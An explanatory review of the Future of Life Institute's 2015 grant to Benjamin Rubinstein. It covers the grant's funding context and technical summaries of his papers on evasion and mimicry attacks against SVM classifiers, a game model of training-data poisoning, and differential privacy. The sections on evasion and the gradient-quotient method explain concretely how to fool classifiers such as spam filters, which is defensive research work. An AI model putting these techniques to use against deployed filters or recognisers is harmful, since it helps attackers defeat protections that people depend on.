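# The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant to Benjamin Rubinstein for security evaluation of machine learning

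## What the grant paid for and why it counted as AI safety

*Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* was a research project that the computer scientist Benjamin Rubinstein led at the University of Melbourne, with money from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The project was in adversarial machine learning, which studies how learning systems behave when someone deliberately manipulates their data, and how to defend them. Its main promised product was software that would look for weaknesses in such systems. FLI recommended $98,532 for the work, according to the grant's entry on its website, *Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The university's project record, also titled *Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, lists the project as completed, with a funding period of 2015 to 2018 and grant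 number 2015-144961.

Rubinstein received his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010 and joined Melbourne in 2013 after four years in industry laboratories, according to Building 4.0's *Nominee Director Prof. Ben Rubinstein*. Before the grant, he co-wrote studies of how an attacker can corrupt the training of anomaly detectors, which are programs that flag unusual network traffic. By then he had also co-written studies of the security of support vector machines (SVMs), which are classifiers that separate classes with the widest possible gap. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2011) also set out open problems about how an attacker can find a low-effort input that a classifier will let through, while querying the classifier as few times as possible.

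### The 2015 round

The grant came out of a competition. In January 2015 FLI held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico, after which Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI's call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), offered about $6 million in a first wave, for projects of up to three years. That March, the Future of Life Institute (2015) reported about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million. FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. On 1 July, *And the winners are*, by FLI's president (Tegmark, 2015), named 37 teams as "recommended for funding". FLI recommended the teams to a fund it advised at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and the fund made the grants.

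Musk's share was capped at $6 million. By its own account, the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, concluded during the review that this would leave good proposals unfunded, so it added $1,186,000.

FLI's totals for the round differ. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, put the sum at about $7 million. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7.1 million, and the programme's web page, the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. All three sources list 37 recipients. The recommended awards itemised in the annual report add up to $6,704,830, which is about $7 million but matches neither of the other figures. FLI doesn't explain the differences, but the $7.1 million may be the money available, since the two donors' contributions come to $7,186,000,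 and the $6.5 million may reflect awards that shrank or lapsed after the announcement.

Rubinstein's award was among the smaller ones, and the rules of the round may partly explain its size. FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, which Open Philanthropy thought had pushed budgets down. Three awards, including Rubinstein's, were between $98,000 and $100,000. His $98,532 was spread over three years, which is less than $33,000 a year. In a review of the round a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy was surprised by three-year projects with an average budget of around $60,000 a year, which it estimated was less than the cost of one graduate student. Rubinstein's grant could therefore pay for part of a junior researcher's time, but hardly for a team of software engineers. FLI also issued its multi-year awards as a series of one-year grants, which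 some grantees said made it harder to plan work and hire people.

FLI limited overheads, the share a university keeps for its general costs, to 15 per cent. It also preferred proposals that would make their results freely available, and gave open-source software as an example.

### Evasion, mimicry and poisoning

A spam filter can illustrate the attacks that Rubinstein wanted to automate. Suppose a mail provider trains a filter on messages that users have marked as spam or legitimate. A spammer takes an advertisement that the filter blocks and adds and removes words until the filter lets it through. This is an evasion attack, which changes an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. Now suppose the filter sorts mail into several folders, and the spammer wants the advertisement to land in the folder for messages from the bank. This is a mimicry attack, an evasion attack that aims for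 a particular wrong class.

A poisoning attack happens earlier, when the attacker manipulates the training data so that the resulting model is wrong. The spammer opens several hundred accounts, sends the advertisement to all of them and marks it as legitimate in each, so that the next version of the filter learns from mislabeled examples. This can affect far more than the spammer's own messages, because every user of the filter gets the corrupted model.

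### The technical plan

Rubinstein's technical abstract treats both evasion and poisoning as optimisation problems. For evasion, let x be the original input written as a list of numbers, f(x) the class that the model assigns to it, and δ the attacker's change. The attacker looks for the smallest change that alters the class:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

The bars denote a measure of the change's size, such as the number of altered words in a message or the total change in the brightness of an image's pixels. For mimicry the condition becomes f(x + δ) = t, where t is the class the attacker wants. The size of the smallest successful change is also useful to a defender, because it indicates how much effort an attack takes. Rubinstein described the aim of the work in an interview with the university's magazine: "You need to make your system costly to breach" (Harrison, 2015, *The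 rise of the machines*).

In the poisoning problem, the attacker changes the training data to maximise the error of the resulting model. This is harder to solve because the effect of any change depends on what the model would learn from it.

The abstract proposes projected subgradient descent as the method for both. Gradient descent lowers a function's value by repeated small steps in the direction of steepest decrease. It cannot work on the class label directly, because the label stays constant as the input changes and then jumps. It is usually applied instead to the score behind the label, such as a number for how strongly a filter rates an email as spam. A subgradient replaces the slope where a function has a kink, as the function minimised in training an SVM does. After each step, the projection moves the result to the nearest point in the set of allowed changes.

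A toy spam filter with three words illustrates the procedure. It adds 2 points for each "free" and 1 for each "winner", subtracts 1 for each "meeting", subtracts 1 overall, and blocks any message that scores above zero. An advertisement that contains "free" and "winner" once each scores 2. Steepest descent would remove those words and add "meeting". The spammer needs both sales words, so the only allowed change is adding "meeting", and the projection cancels the removals and keeps the addition. The score falls to 1 after one step and 0 after two, so the advertisement gets through with two extra words. Real models have thousands of inputs and curved boundaries between classes. On those models, descent can stop at a low point where the model still gives the right answer, and the attack fails even though a successful change exists.

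Each step requires the derivatives of the score, which differ from model to model. Rubinstein's solution was automatic differentiation, in which software computes the derivatives of a program from its code, so nobody has to derive them by hand. The software breaks the program into elementary operations such as addition and multiplication, whose derivatives it already has, and combines those derivatives using the chain rule. Given the code of a spam filter or a face recogniser, it computes the derivatives needed to attack that model. The same tool could therefore be used on many models, which explains the abstract's reference to evaluating "learning systems in general".

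The approach requires the system's code, which an organisation testing its own system has but an outside attacker often does not. The 2011 paper by Nelson and colleagues concerned an attacker who could only send queries. Gradient descent also does not work on a model made up of hard yes-or-no rules, because the model's output is flat almost everywhere.

The published abstract covers only evasion and poisoning, and does not mention privacy. AIPS's award profile, *Dr Benjamin Rubinstein*, lists the effects of data analysis on users' privacy as a strand of his research, alongside the robustness of cyber-defences. A paper of his on privacy from these years could have come from that strand, so attributing it to the grant requires evidence linking the two.

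### The tool as Rubinstein described it in 2016

In *AI Researcher Benjamin Rubinstein*, a profile FLI published a year into the project, Rubinstein said he wanted a tool that any company or government agency could run against its own machine learning system (Kumar, 2016). The tool would attack the system, try to fool it and report its weaknesses. Rubinstein compared this to inspecting a castle for its owner, where his group would "walk around the perimeter and look for holes in the walls" rather than supply a new castle. The owner could then retrain the system on the inputs that had fooled it. After inspecting many systems, the tool was also supposed to find patterns across them and advise an agency whether to strengthen its current system or switch to another.

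The example in the profile is face recognition. Given a photograph and a face-recognition program, the software would work out how to alter the photograph so that the program failed to recognise the person or mistook them for someone else. Rubinstein's group had built a demonstration of the second case, a mimicry attack. It showed two faces that look different to a human viewer, one of them modified so that the system treated both as the same person. This demonstration is the only working program in Kumar's account.

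Rubinstein gave two reasons for building the tool. The first was that attackers have an advantage, because they have to succeed at only one point while defenders have to succeed at all of them. The second was that existing methods were theoretical and left too much of the mathematics to security staff, who do not have time to redo an analysis for every new learning system. Automatic differentiation addresses the second problem. It helps less with the first, because a tool that searches by gradient descent finds some vulnerabilities but cannot certify that there are no others.

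### Whether the project was AI safety

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out FLI's research agenda, which was the basis for the grant programme. It divides research on robust AI into four areas: verification (whether a system meets its formal specification), validity (whether the specification was the right one), control (whether people can still correct the system once it is running) and security ("how to prevent intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties"). FLI repeated this definition of security in the call for proposals. The project fits the definition because a spammer who poisons a filter is an unauthorised party who manipulates it on purpose.

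Rubinstein's proposal fits the agenda's examples less well. Under near-term security, Russell and colleagues discussed software bugs, the use of machine learning to detect intrusions and malware, and ways for networked systems to determine which parties to trust. For the long term, they discussed "containers" to restrict AI systems whose makers could not vouch for their behaviour. Neither list includes evasion or poisoning of a learned model, which Rubinstein proposed to study.

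In the call, FLI also said it would give priority to research that keeps AI beneficial even if AI comes to far exceed its present abilities. Near-term problems qualified if solving them was likely to be an important first step towards long-term solutions. The lay summary of Rubinstein's project describes its tools in almost the same terms, as "a first step towards general-purpose, secure machine learning".

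In VICE's *We Spoke to a Researcher Working to Stop AI from Killing Us*, an interview from the month of the announcement, Rubinstein called his question a "short-term problem". He wanted to know how far someone could push a learning system in the wrong direction by deliberately feeding it slightly false data. The adversary he had in mind misleads the algorithm rather than exploiting a bug in the code, and his examples were hospital monitors and autonomous weapons that go off at random. He thought a *Terminator* scenario was possible in theory but unlikely in his lifetime, and he expected small accidents to slow the use of AI before anything worse happened.

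An obvious objection is that this was present-day cybersecurity under another name. The applications in the abstract are internet advertising, credit risk, health analytics and electricity grids, all fields where firms already had reasons to pay for protection. The objection has some force because FLI meant its grants to support research that would otherwise go undone. It warned in its call that a good candidate for an FLI grant would generally not be a good candidate for the usual public agencies or corporate laboratories. Open Philanthropy singled out other directions in the round as most promising, including transparency, calibrated uncertainty and learning what humans value. In a later review of the round, it said it had become more worried about proposals that addressed safety in name but in practice continued work the researchers would have done anyway. It did not identify those projects,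 so the review can't be read as a judgment of Rubinstein's. But he had been publishing on attacks against classifiers for years, so it is fair to ask whether he would have done this work without the grant.

FLI did not require work on advanced AI, and the project qualified as near-term research as long as the problem it addressed was likely to persist. There was good reason to think it would. A system that learns from data can go wrong when someone tampers with the data, and making the system more capable does not by itself remove that dependence. A successful attack also does more harm as people hand over more decisions to the system. Russell and colleagues likewise expected that near-term security topics might matter more in the long run. Later practice weakly supports counting such work as AI safety. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate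 research areas from a single list of 105 that covers both the reliability and the security of AI, on the ground that both kinds of work prevent severe harm. However, the surveyors chose that grouping themselves, and it does not show that any particular security project helped.

On balance, FLI had good grounds to count the project as AI safety under its own definition. The harder condition to meet was that the work would otherwise go undone, and the public record of the grant contains no evidence either way.

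## Two papers on attacks against classifiers

The university's record of the project lists two publications, one on each kind of attack in Rubinstein's plan. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) studies evasion. *Large-Scale Strategic Games and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alpcan, Rubinstein and Leckie, 2016) models poisoning as a game. Neither paper mentions automatic differentiation, which was to be the main method of the planned software.

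The evidence of FLI funding is stronger for the paper on games, which lists "grant FLI-RFP-AI1" beside two grants from the Australian Research Council. The university's entry for Alpcan and colleagues has the same note. The code looks like a label for FLI's 2015 call for proposals rather than for one award, but Rubinstein held an award from that round. The 2017 preprint on evasion was published as Han and Rubinstein (2018) in a workshop at AAAI, a large AI conference held in New Orleans that February. Neither the preprint nor the university's entry for the published version has a funding note, so the paper's link to the grant rests on the project record.

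### Support vector machines and the RBF kernel

An SVM sorts inputs into two classes by computing a score and checking its sign. For a new input x, the score is

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

Here xᵢ is a training point, yᵢ is its class (+1 or −1), αᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. Training gives a weight above zero only to the points that fix the boundary between the classes, which are the support vectors. The function k, called the kernel, measures how similar x is to each of them. A linear SVM uses a simple kernel that produces a flat boundary. Han and Rubinstein concentrated on the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which allows curved ones:

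k(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²)

The similarity is 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A larger γ makes it fall faster, so each support vector affects the score over a smaller area around it.

### Why a large γ stalls the attack

Gradient descent needs a slope to follow. For a single support vector of weight 1 at distance d from the input, the slope of the score has size 2γd·exp(−γd²). At a distance of 0.5, this is about 0.8 for γ = 10 and about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ for γ = 100. With the larger γ, the score is almost flat, and a step proportional to the slope barely changes the input.

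A tiny slope alone would not defeat the method, because an attacker could scale it up to get a step of normal size. But the step can also point in the wrong direction. Suppose the input lies 0.5 from a support vector of its own class and 1 from a support vector of the other class, both of weight 1. With γ = 1, the two contribute about equally to the slope (0.78 and 0.74). With γ = 10, they contribute 0.82 and 0.0009, so the step depends almost entirely on the input's own class. The attack then pushes the input away from its own class without drawing it towards the other, and the input can end up in the empty space between them.

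Han and Rubinstein showed this on a toy dataset with two features. They trained two SVMs, one with γ = 100 and one with γ = 10,000, and both classified every test point correctly. They then attacked each model from the same two starting points. Both points reached the boundary with γ = 100, but with γ = 10,000 they moved away from it or took far more steps to reach it.

The problem of empty regions was already known. Han and Rubinstein credit Battista Biggio and colleagues with the first use of gradient descent for evasion. In 2013, Biggio's team had added a term to the attack that draws the input towards regions where examples of the target class are common, as lecture notes from Northeastern University explain. Han and Rubinstein tested descent on the score alone, so their results apply to the attack without this term.

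### The experiments

Han and Rubinstein used three datasets. MNIST and USPS consist of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Spambase describes 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, with 57 numbers each. Most of the models separated two classes, such as the digits 1 and 2. An attack succeeded if the model misclassified the altered input within 30 steps. More steps would have raised the success rate but would have made the changes obvious to anyone checking the input.

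The attack's success rate at turning a 1 into a 2 on MNIST fell from 100% at γ = 0.05 to 36.3% at γ = 0.125 and 1.5% at γ = 0.5. Accuracy on unaltered digits stayed above 98%, so the protection seemed to reduce it very little. The attack succeeded every time against linear SVMs. Han and Rubinstein describe the sharp drop in success rate as a phase transition. They found it again on both digit datasets when they capped the total change and the change to any single pixel.

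The rest of their results fit this pattern less neatly. At γ = 0.05, every attempt to make the model read a 1 as a 2 succeeded, but 83% of attempts to make the same model read a 2 as a 1 failed. On Spambase, the success rate for passing off spam as legitimate mail fell from 41.8% to 13.3% as γ rose 500-fold, which is closer to a gradual decline than a phase transition. The 1.5% figure also comes from a model with a much lower penalty for misclassified training points than the others in its series, although Han and Rubinstein found that this penalty mattered much less than γ.

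They also wanted to predict how vulnerable a model is without attacking it. For each support vector of one class, they measured the distance to the nearest support vector of the other class, then calculated the share for which this distance was at most 2/√γ. At that distance the kernel has fallen to exp(−4), or about 0.02, so the share is a rough measure of how many support vectors still have any influence at the edge of the other class. The larger the share, the more likely it is that the slope leads across the boundary.

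| γ | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Support vectors within 2/√γ of the other class | Success in turning 1 into 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 68.4% | 90.1% |
| 0.11 | 99.7% | 55.0% | 68.9% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 35.0% | 36.3% |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 0.1% | 1.5% |

The measure follows the success rate closely here, but it can be far off for other digits. For attacks that tried to turn a 1 into a 0 on USPS at γ = 0.06, the measure was 98.3%, but only 8.0% succeeded. For attacks that tried to turn a 5 into a 7 on MNIST at γ = 0.1, the measure was 0.2%, but 41.8% succeeded, so a defender who relied on it would have thought the model safe.

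### The gradient-quotient method

A classifier for all ten digits computes one score per digit and chooses the highest. Gradient descent lowers the top score, but it may lower the runner-up as well and leave their order unchanged. Han and Rubinstein proposed following the ratio of the two scores instead:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − εₜ∇(f₁/f₂)

Here xₜ is the input after t steps, εₜ is the step size, f₁ is the highest score and f₂ is the second-highest score. For a mimicry attack, f₂ is instead the score of the class the attacker wants.

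The quotient rule suggests why this helps. When both scores are positive, the slope of the ratio is proportional to ∇f₁/f₁ − ∇f₂/f₂, so each score's slope is divided by the score itself. For a single support vector with b = 0, this relative slope has size 2γd. In the earlier example with γ = 100, it is 100, while the plain slope was 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. Even a very small slope in the other class's score can therefore affect the direction of the attack.

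On ten-class MNIST with γ = 0.5, the new method raised the success rate from about 24% to 100%, and the rate stayed at 100% for every γ that Han and Rubinstein tried between 0.01 and 10. On USPS it reached only 71.2%, against 38.2% for gradient descent. The runner-up's score there was always negative, so the ratio could fall because the top score rose, when the attacker wants the top score to fall. The same problem arose with an RBF network, a related type of model, where the new method did slightly worse than gradient descent (74.1% against 79.9%). The problem also made the digit 0 hard to mimic. Turning the input into a 6 first, and then into a 0, doubled the success rate.

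The method does not apply to two-class problems. In a two-class SVM, one class's score is the negative of the other's, so their ratio is always −1 and has no slope to follow.

### Whether the stalled models were safe

Han and Rubinstein conclude that "carefully reduced kernel smoothness can significantly increase robustness to the attack", meaning that a larger γ helps against gradient descent. They add that they are not suggesting a larger γ makes a model robust in general, and their ten-class MNIST results support this caveat. The quotient method succeeded every time against the models that had resisted gradient descent about three-quarters of the time, with changes of about the same average size as in gradient descent's successes. Inputs that would fool these models existed, but gradient descent had failed to find them.

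The quotient attack also worked without access to the target model. Han and Rubinstein trained a separate SVM on different MNIST images, computed the attack on that SVM and used the same changes against the target. Between 65% and 72% of these attacks succeeded within 15 steps, compared with about 24% for gradient descent with full knowledge of the target and 30 steps.

The paper offers no stronger attack on two-class models, so their safety remains an open question. The lower success rate on USPS is also ambiguous. Han and Rubinstein link it to their finding that a wider gap between classes makes a model more robust. But the negative scores are a known weakness of their attack, and a better attack might have done as well on USPS as theirs did on MNIST.

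The same problem soon appeared in defences for neural networks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design left an attacker without a useful slope to follow. The researchers built attacks to get round this, and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. One technique was to run the real model forwards but compute the slope from a smooth approximation of the part that blocked it.

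Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of such defences. One is that attackers without access to the model do better than attackers with access. The result with the separate SVM resembles this, although Han and Rubinstein used different methods in the two cases. Athalye and colleagues objected to limits on an attacker's computation, and ran between 100 and 10,000 steps where necessary. Han and Rubinstein stopped at 30 steps to keep the changes from becoming obvious, but a direct cap on the size of the change would achieve this without stopping the search early.

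However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list of warning signs does not cover every kind of obfuscation, although researchers had begun to treat it as a sufficient test.

A two-class model can also stall an attack unintentionally. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) attacked models that decide whether a voter has marked a bubble on a ballot. One neural network still classified 30.4% of images correctly under a standard attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. With no effective limit on the changes, the figure rose to 64.4%, although loosening the limit should never make an attack less effective. The network was so confident in its answers that the computer's arithmetic rounded the slope the attack follows to zero. When the researchers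 instead attacked the difference between the network's two raw scores, accuracy fell to zero with changes of at most 4/255.

Mahmood and colleagues believed they were the first to see this effect in models without a defence, but Han and Rubinstein's large-γ SVMs look like an earlier example. The remedy would not work on those SVMs, because the difference between the two classes' scores is twice the single score and so is flat in the same places. Mahmood and colleagues tested only linear SVMs and left the RBF kernel for future work.

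Current advice is to attack a model in several ways before calling it robust. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences that had been tested against weak ones. It calls for adaptive attacks, which evaluators design for the particular defence. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, add that faulty attack code and unequal computing budgets can make a model look safer than it is. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats the established advice to use adaptive attacks, use several kinds of attack, and check that each has run long enough to settle. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) cautions that robustness figures depend heavily on the attack's settings.

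An obvious check on Han and Rubinstein's two-class SVMs would be an attack that needs no slope. NIST describes attacks that use only the model's predicted labels. One way to do this is to start from an input that the model already misclassifies and move along the boundary. If such an attack also failed to find small successful changes, the case for choosing a large γ as a defence would be much stronger. NIST lists three defences that have held up: training on adversarial examples, averaging predictions over random noise, and formal verification.

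### A game over poisoned training data

Alpcan and colleagues mainly studied games in which each player has very many decisions to make, and how simplifying such a game changes its outcome. They applied their ideas to a game between a defender who trains a linear SVM and an attacker who first distorts some of the training points.

The defender simplifies the data in two ways. Random projection replaces the original features with a smaller number of randomly weighted sums of them. With enough sums, the distances between data points very probably stay almost unchanged (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). Random sampling discards some of the points. Both save computation, and Alpcan and colleagues expected them to also provide some robustness against the attacker.

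The players compete over the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training points. Let M be the margin the SVM would learn from the full, clean data, and M̃ the margin it learns from the simplified and distorted data. The defender wants to keep the difference between them small, and the attacker wants to make it large. Alpcan and colleagues derive this bound:

M̃² ≥ β(1 − φ − 2δ)M²

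The term φ is the error from projection and grows as the defender keeps fewer dimensions. The term δ is the size of the attacker's distortion relative to the data, and β, which is at least 1, grows as the defender discards more points. If β = 1, φ = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the squared margin is at least half its original value. With the same β and φ, the bound gives no guarantee once δ reaches 0.45.

One step of the derivation does not hold as printed, because it applies the triangle inequality to squared lengths. Suppose the distortion cancels half of a quantity of length 1. Then δ is 0.25, and the paper's inequality implies that the squared length of the remainder is at least 0.75, but it is 0.25. The formula is still a reasonable guide to what affects the margin, but a defender could not rely on it as a guarantee.

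In the game, the defender tries to make β(1 − φ − 2δ) large and the attacker tries to make it small. Projecting the data onto fewer dimensions reduces the defender's computation but increases φ. A larger distortion can do more damage, but it takes the attacker more effort or increases the risk of detection.

The defender faces no such trade-off in sampling. Discarding points saves computation and also increases β, because a boundary has more room when there are fewer points to separate. As long as the bracket is positive, the defender therefore scores better under the formula by discarding more data, even though a classifier trained on very few examples would probably make more mistakes. Alpcan and colleagues assume that none of these changes widens the margin beyond its original value, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. The problem arises because they score the game by the margin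 instead of the classifier's errors.

Alpcan and colleagues did not solve the game, which they note requires numerical methods because β, φ and δ are nonlinear. They leave practical algorithms to future work. They also ran no experiments, so the paper provides no evidence of how well projection or sampling would protect a real classifier from poisoning.

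## The differential privacy papers and their link to the grant

While he held the grant, Rubinstein also co-wrote papers on protecting the privacy of people whose records are in a dataset. One of them, *On the Differential Privacy of Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Rubinstein and Dimitrakakis, 2016), proposed four ways to publish the results of a statistical analysis without exposing anyone's record. FLI counts this paper among the results of its 2015 grants, but credits it to a different researcher's grant.

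### What differential privacy protects against

If a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have a certain disease, someone who already knows the diagnosis of every patient but one can work out the last by subtraction. This requires no tampering with the data, and removing names from the records would not prevent it, because the calculation uses only the published total and the diagnoses the person already knows.

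Differential privacy limits this kind of leak by making the published result partly random. Let M be the procedure that turns a dataset into a result. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set R of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ R]

At ε = 0.1, changing one person's record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.72, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. A common way to meet the condition is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero. The average size of the noise, called its scale, is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one record can change the result. One patient changes the hospital's count by at most 1, so at ε = 0.1 the published figure would be off by 10 patients on average.

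The attackers in Rubinstein's grant proposal manipulate data to change what a model does, while privacy attackers try to infer the data from what the model has learned. Dimitrakakis, Nelson and colleagues (2013) argued that the two problems are linked in *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling*, which Rubinstein co-wrote. If a small change in the training data barely changes what a system learns, then its output reveals little about any one record, and a few false records cannot do much damage.

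The link is weaker when an attacker changes many records, because the factor in the definition becomes e^(kε) for k records. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.65 for 5 records and about 22,000 for 100, which is too large to give meaningful protection. Differential privacy of the training data also does not prevent evasion, which happens after training.

### Four ways to publish what a model has learned

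Zhang and colleagues considered a statistician who wants to share the result of a Bayesian analysis, for example when a hospital lets a drug company build on its findings about a treatment. The analysis starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the statistician believes before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior.

For yes-or-no data, the update adds counts to the prior's parameters. One example is the share of spam messages that contain the word "free". A Beta(1, 1) prior treats every share between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If 15 of 20 spam messages contain the word, the posterior is Beta(1 + 15, 1 + 5), with a mean of 16/22, or about 0.73. Anyone who knows the prior can subtract its parameters from the posterior's and recover the counts of 15 and 5.

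The paper extends this to Bayesian networks, which are graphs with an arrow to each variable from its parents, the variables it directly depends on. In a naïve Bayes classifier, the class label is the only parent of every feature. A naïve Bayes filter with 16 yes-or-no features needs 66 counts, two for the label and four for each feature.

**Noise on the counts.** Changing one record can lower one count and raise another for each variable, so the total change is at most twice the number of variables. With 16 features and a label, the noise on every count has scale 2 × 17/ε, or 34 at ε = 1. Zhang and colleagues trained their example on only 50 records. They set noisy counts below 0 to 0 and those above 50 to 50, so a true count of 15 would come out as exactly 0 or 50 about half the time. The noise does not grow with the dataset, so it would hardly matter with 50,000 records.

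This noise reduces accuracy less when the graph has few arrows, because the counts are larger. A variable with k yes-or-no parents needs a pair of counts for each of the 2^k combinations of their values. With three parents, the 50 records are spread over eight pairs, or about six records per pair, and every count still gets noise of scale 34.

Adding noise to each count separately makes the published tables contradict each other. The table for "free" might add up to 20 spam messages and the table for "winner" to 45, so the recipient would know that someone had altered the figures. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding noise to the counts' Fourier coefficients, which for yes-or-no data are sums and differences of counts.

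Suppose that 15 spam messages contain "free" and 5 do not, while 6 legitimate messages contain it and 24 do not. Apart from a constant factor, the four coefficients are:

- the total number of messages, 50
- legitimate messages minus spam, 30 − 20 = 10
- messages without "free" minus messages with it, 29 − 21 = 8
- spam with "free" and legitimate mail without it, minus all other messages, 39 − 11 = 28

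The number of spam messages with "free" is then (50 − 10 − 8 + 28)/4 = 15. The table for "winner" uses the same noisy values for the first two coefficients, so both tables show the same total number of spam messages.

Here too, the graph determines the amount of noise. The method needs one coefficient for every subset of a variable and its parents, counting subsets shared by several tables only once. The 17-variable example needs 34 coefficients. One record can change each by at most 2, so each gets noise of scale 68 at ε = 1. After conversion back to counts, the noise on each feature count has a standard deviation of about 48, the same as with separate noise, so in this example the method gains consistency without reducing the noise.

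Negative counts would also reveal the noise, so the method adds a constant to every count. By the paper's formula, a 90% guarantee against negative counts would require adding about 2,700 to each feature count in this example at ε = 1. Zhang and colleagues report only a small loss of accuracy from this step, so they probably used a much smaller constant.

The statistician can publish random parameter values drawn from the posterior instead of the posterior itself. Dimitrakakis and colleagues had introduced this as a privacy method. It needs no added noise because the draws are already random, although each further draw reveals more about the data. The privacy guarantee requires a limit on how much any single record can change the likelihood of the data, whatever the parameter value. If the log-likelihood changes by at most L, a single draw is 2L-differentially private. The factor of 2 arises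 because the record also affects the constant that makes the posterior's probabilities add up to 1.

Yes-or-no data can violate this condition. If the model gives the word "free" a 0.999 probability of appearing in spam, a spam message without the word is 999 times less likely than one with it, and this ratio grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. The statistician can trim the posterior to exclude such extreme values, or choose a prior that makes them unlikely.

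When a recipient wants only the most probable parameter value, Zhang and colleagues protect privacy by picking a value at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with its posterior density. They proved that the chosen value is likely to have a density close to the maximum, but they did not test the method experimentally.

### The cost in accuracy

The first experiment used 1,000 artificial records from the naïve Bayes model. Zhang and colleagues trained on 50 of them, tested on the rest and averaged the results over 100 repeats. Every private method was less accurate than the ordinary classifier. The Fourier method did slightly worse than adding separate noise to the counts, even though its results left out the 10% of runs that produced negative counts. Posterior sampling did poorly at small ε but overtook the noise methods as ε grew.

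The comparison is not quite fair to the noise methods, whose ε covers a change to a whole record. By the paper's theorem, the sampler's guarantee weakens with the number of variables on which two records differ, so replacing all 17 values could raise the privacy loss to as much as 17 times the stated ε. The trimming rule also requires every probability to be at least exp(−ε/2), which is 0.61 at ε = 1. The two probabilities of a yes-or-no variable cannot both be above a half, so the rule can only work when ε is at least 1.39.

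In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues predicted annual income from 370,000 US census records with 14 demographic features, training on a tenth of the records. Posterior sampling produced only slightly larger errors than ordinary linear regression. A prior concentrated more tightly around zero improved the sampler's privacy guarantee but increased the errors of both methods.

The privacy guarantee behind this result is very weak. The formula in the paper's appendix multiplies the privacy loss by the number of training records, which gives an ε of at least 37,000. That factor seems unnecessary, since neighbouring datasets differ in only one record. Without it, a model whose weights have length 1 still has an ε of at least 17 for two records a distance of 1 apart, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of 24 million. The experiment therefore shows that sampling can be accurate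 on a large dataset, but not that it gives strong privacy at the same time.

Dimitrakakis, Nelson and colleagues (2017) corrected proofs and constants in the theory of posterior sampling they had presented at a conference in 2014. The method still has two practical limits. A single draw adds its own random error to the error already in the data, so it typically takes about twice as many records to match the accuracy of the posterior mean. For most models, software can only draw approximate samples, but the basic privacy guarantee assumes exact ones.

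### Which grant the paper belongs to

In its annual report for 2016, *Making a Difference*, FLI credited the paper to David Parkes, a computer scientist at Harvard. In *AI Researcher David Parkes*, Kumar (2016) also lists it first among the publications of Parkes's $200,000 project on coordinating systems of many AIs. That project's abstract proposes research on "privacy-preserving algorithms", which Rubinstein's abstract does not mention. Kumar's profile of Rubinstein, published the same day, lists no publications.

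Christos Dimitrakakis, who co-wrote both papers on Parkes's list, is probably the connection to Harvard. A revised version of the earlier paper by Dimitrakakis and colleagues lists Harvard as one of his affiliations.

The remaining evidence also counts against a link to Rubinstein's grant. The university's project record lists only the two papers on attacks. In the preprint of their paper, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge only a Swiss research grant, and the conference's online record of the paper lists no funder. The dates make FLI funding of any kind unlikely, since the reference list shows that the researchers accessed the census data on 30 August 2015, two months after FLI announced its awards.

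The evidence linking the paper to Rubinstein's grant is weaker. Zhang and Rubinstein both worked at Melbourne, the paper came out during the grant period, and FLI described it as "aiding security of machine learning", which was also the subject of Rubinstein's project. FLI's list of publications is also incomplete, since it has no papers under Rubinstein's name even though the paper on poisoning games, which acknowledges FLI funding, appeared in December 2016. A paper's absence from the list therefore proves little. But FLI listed this paper under Parkes's name, so it should not count as a result of Rubinstein's grant without better evidence.

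### The papers with Francesco Aldà

Rubinstein wrote three more privacy papers with Francesco Aldà of Ruhr University Bochum. The university's project record lists none of them, so they are best treated as parallel work. *The Bernstein Mechanism* (2015) shows how to publish a whole function, such as a trained classifier, by approximating it with polynomials and adding noise to their coefficients. Aldà and Rubinstein posted it in July 2015, the month FLI announced the grant, so they must have done most of the work before then.

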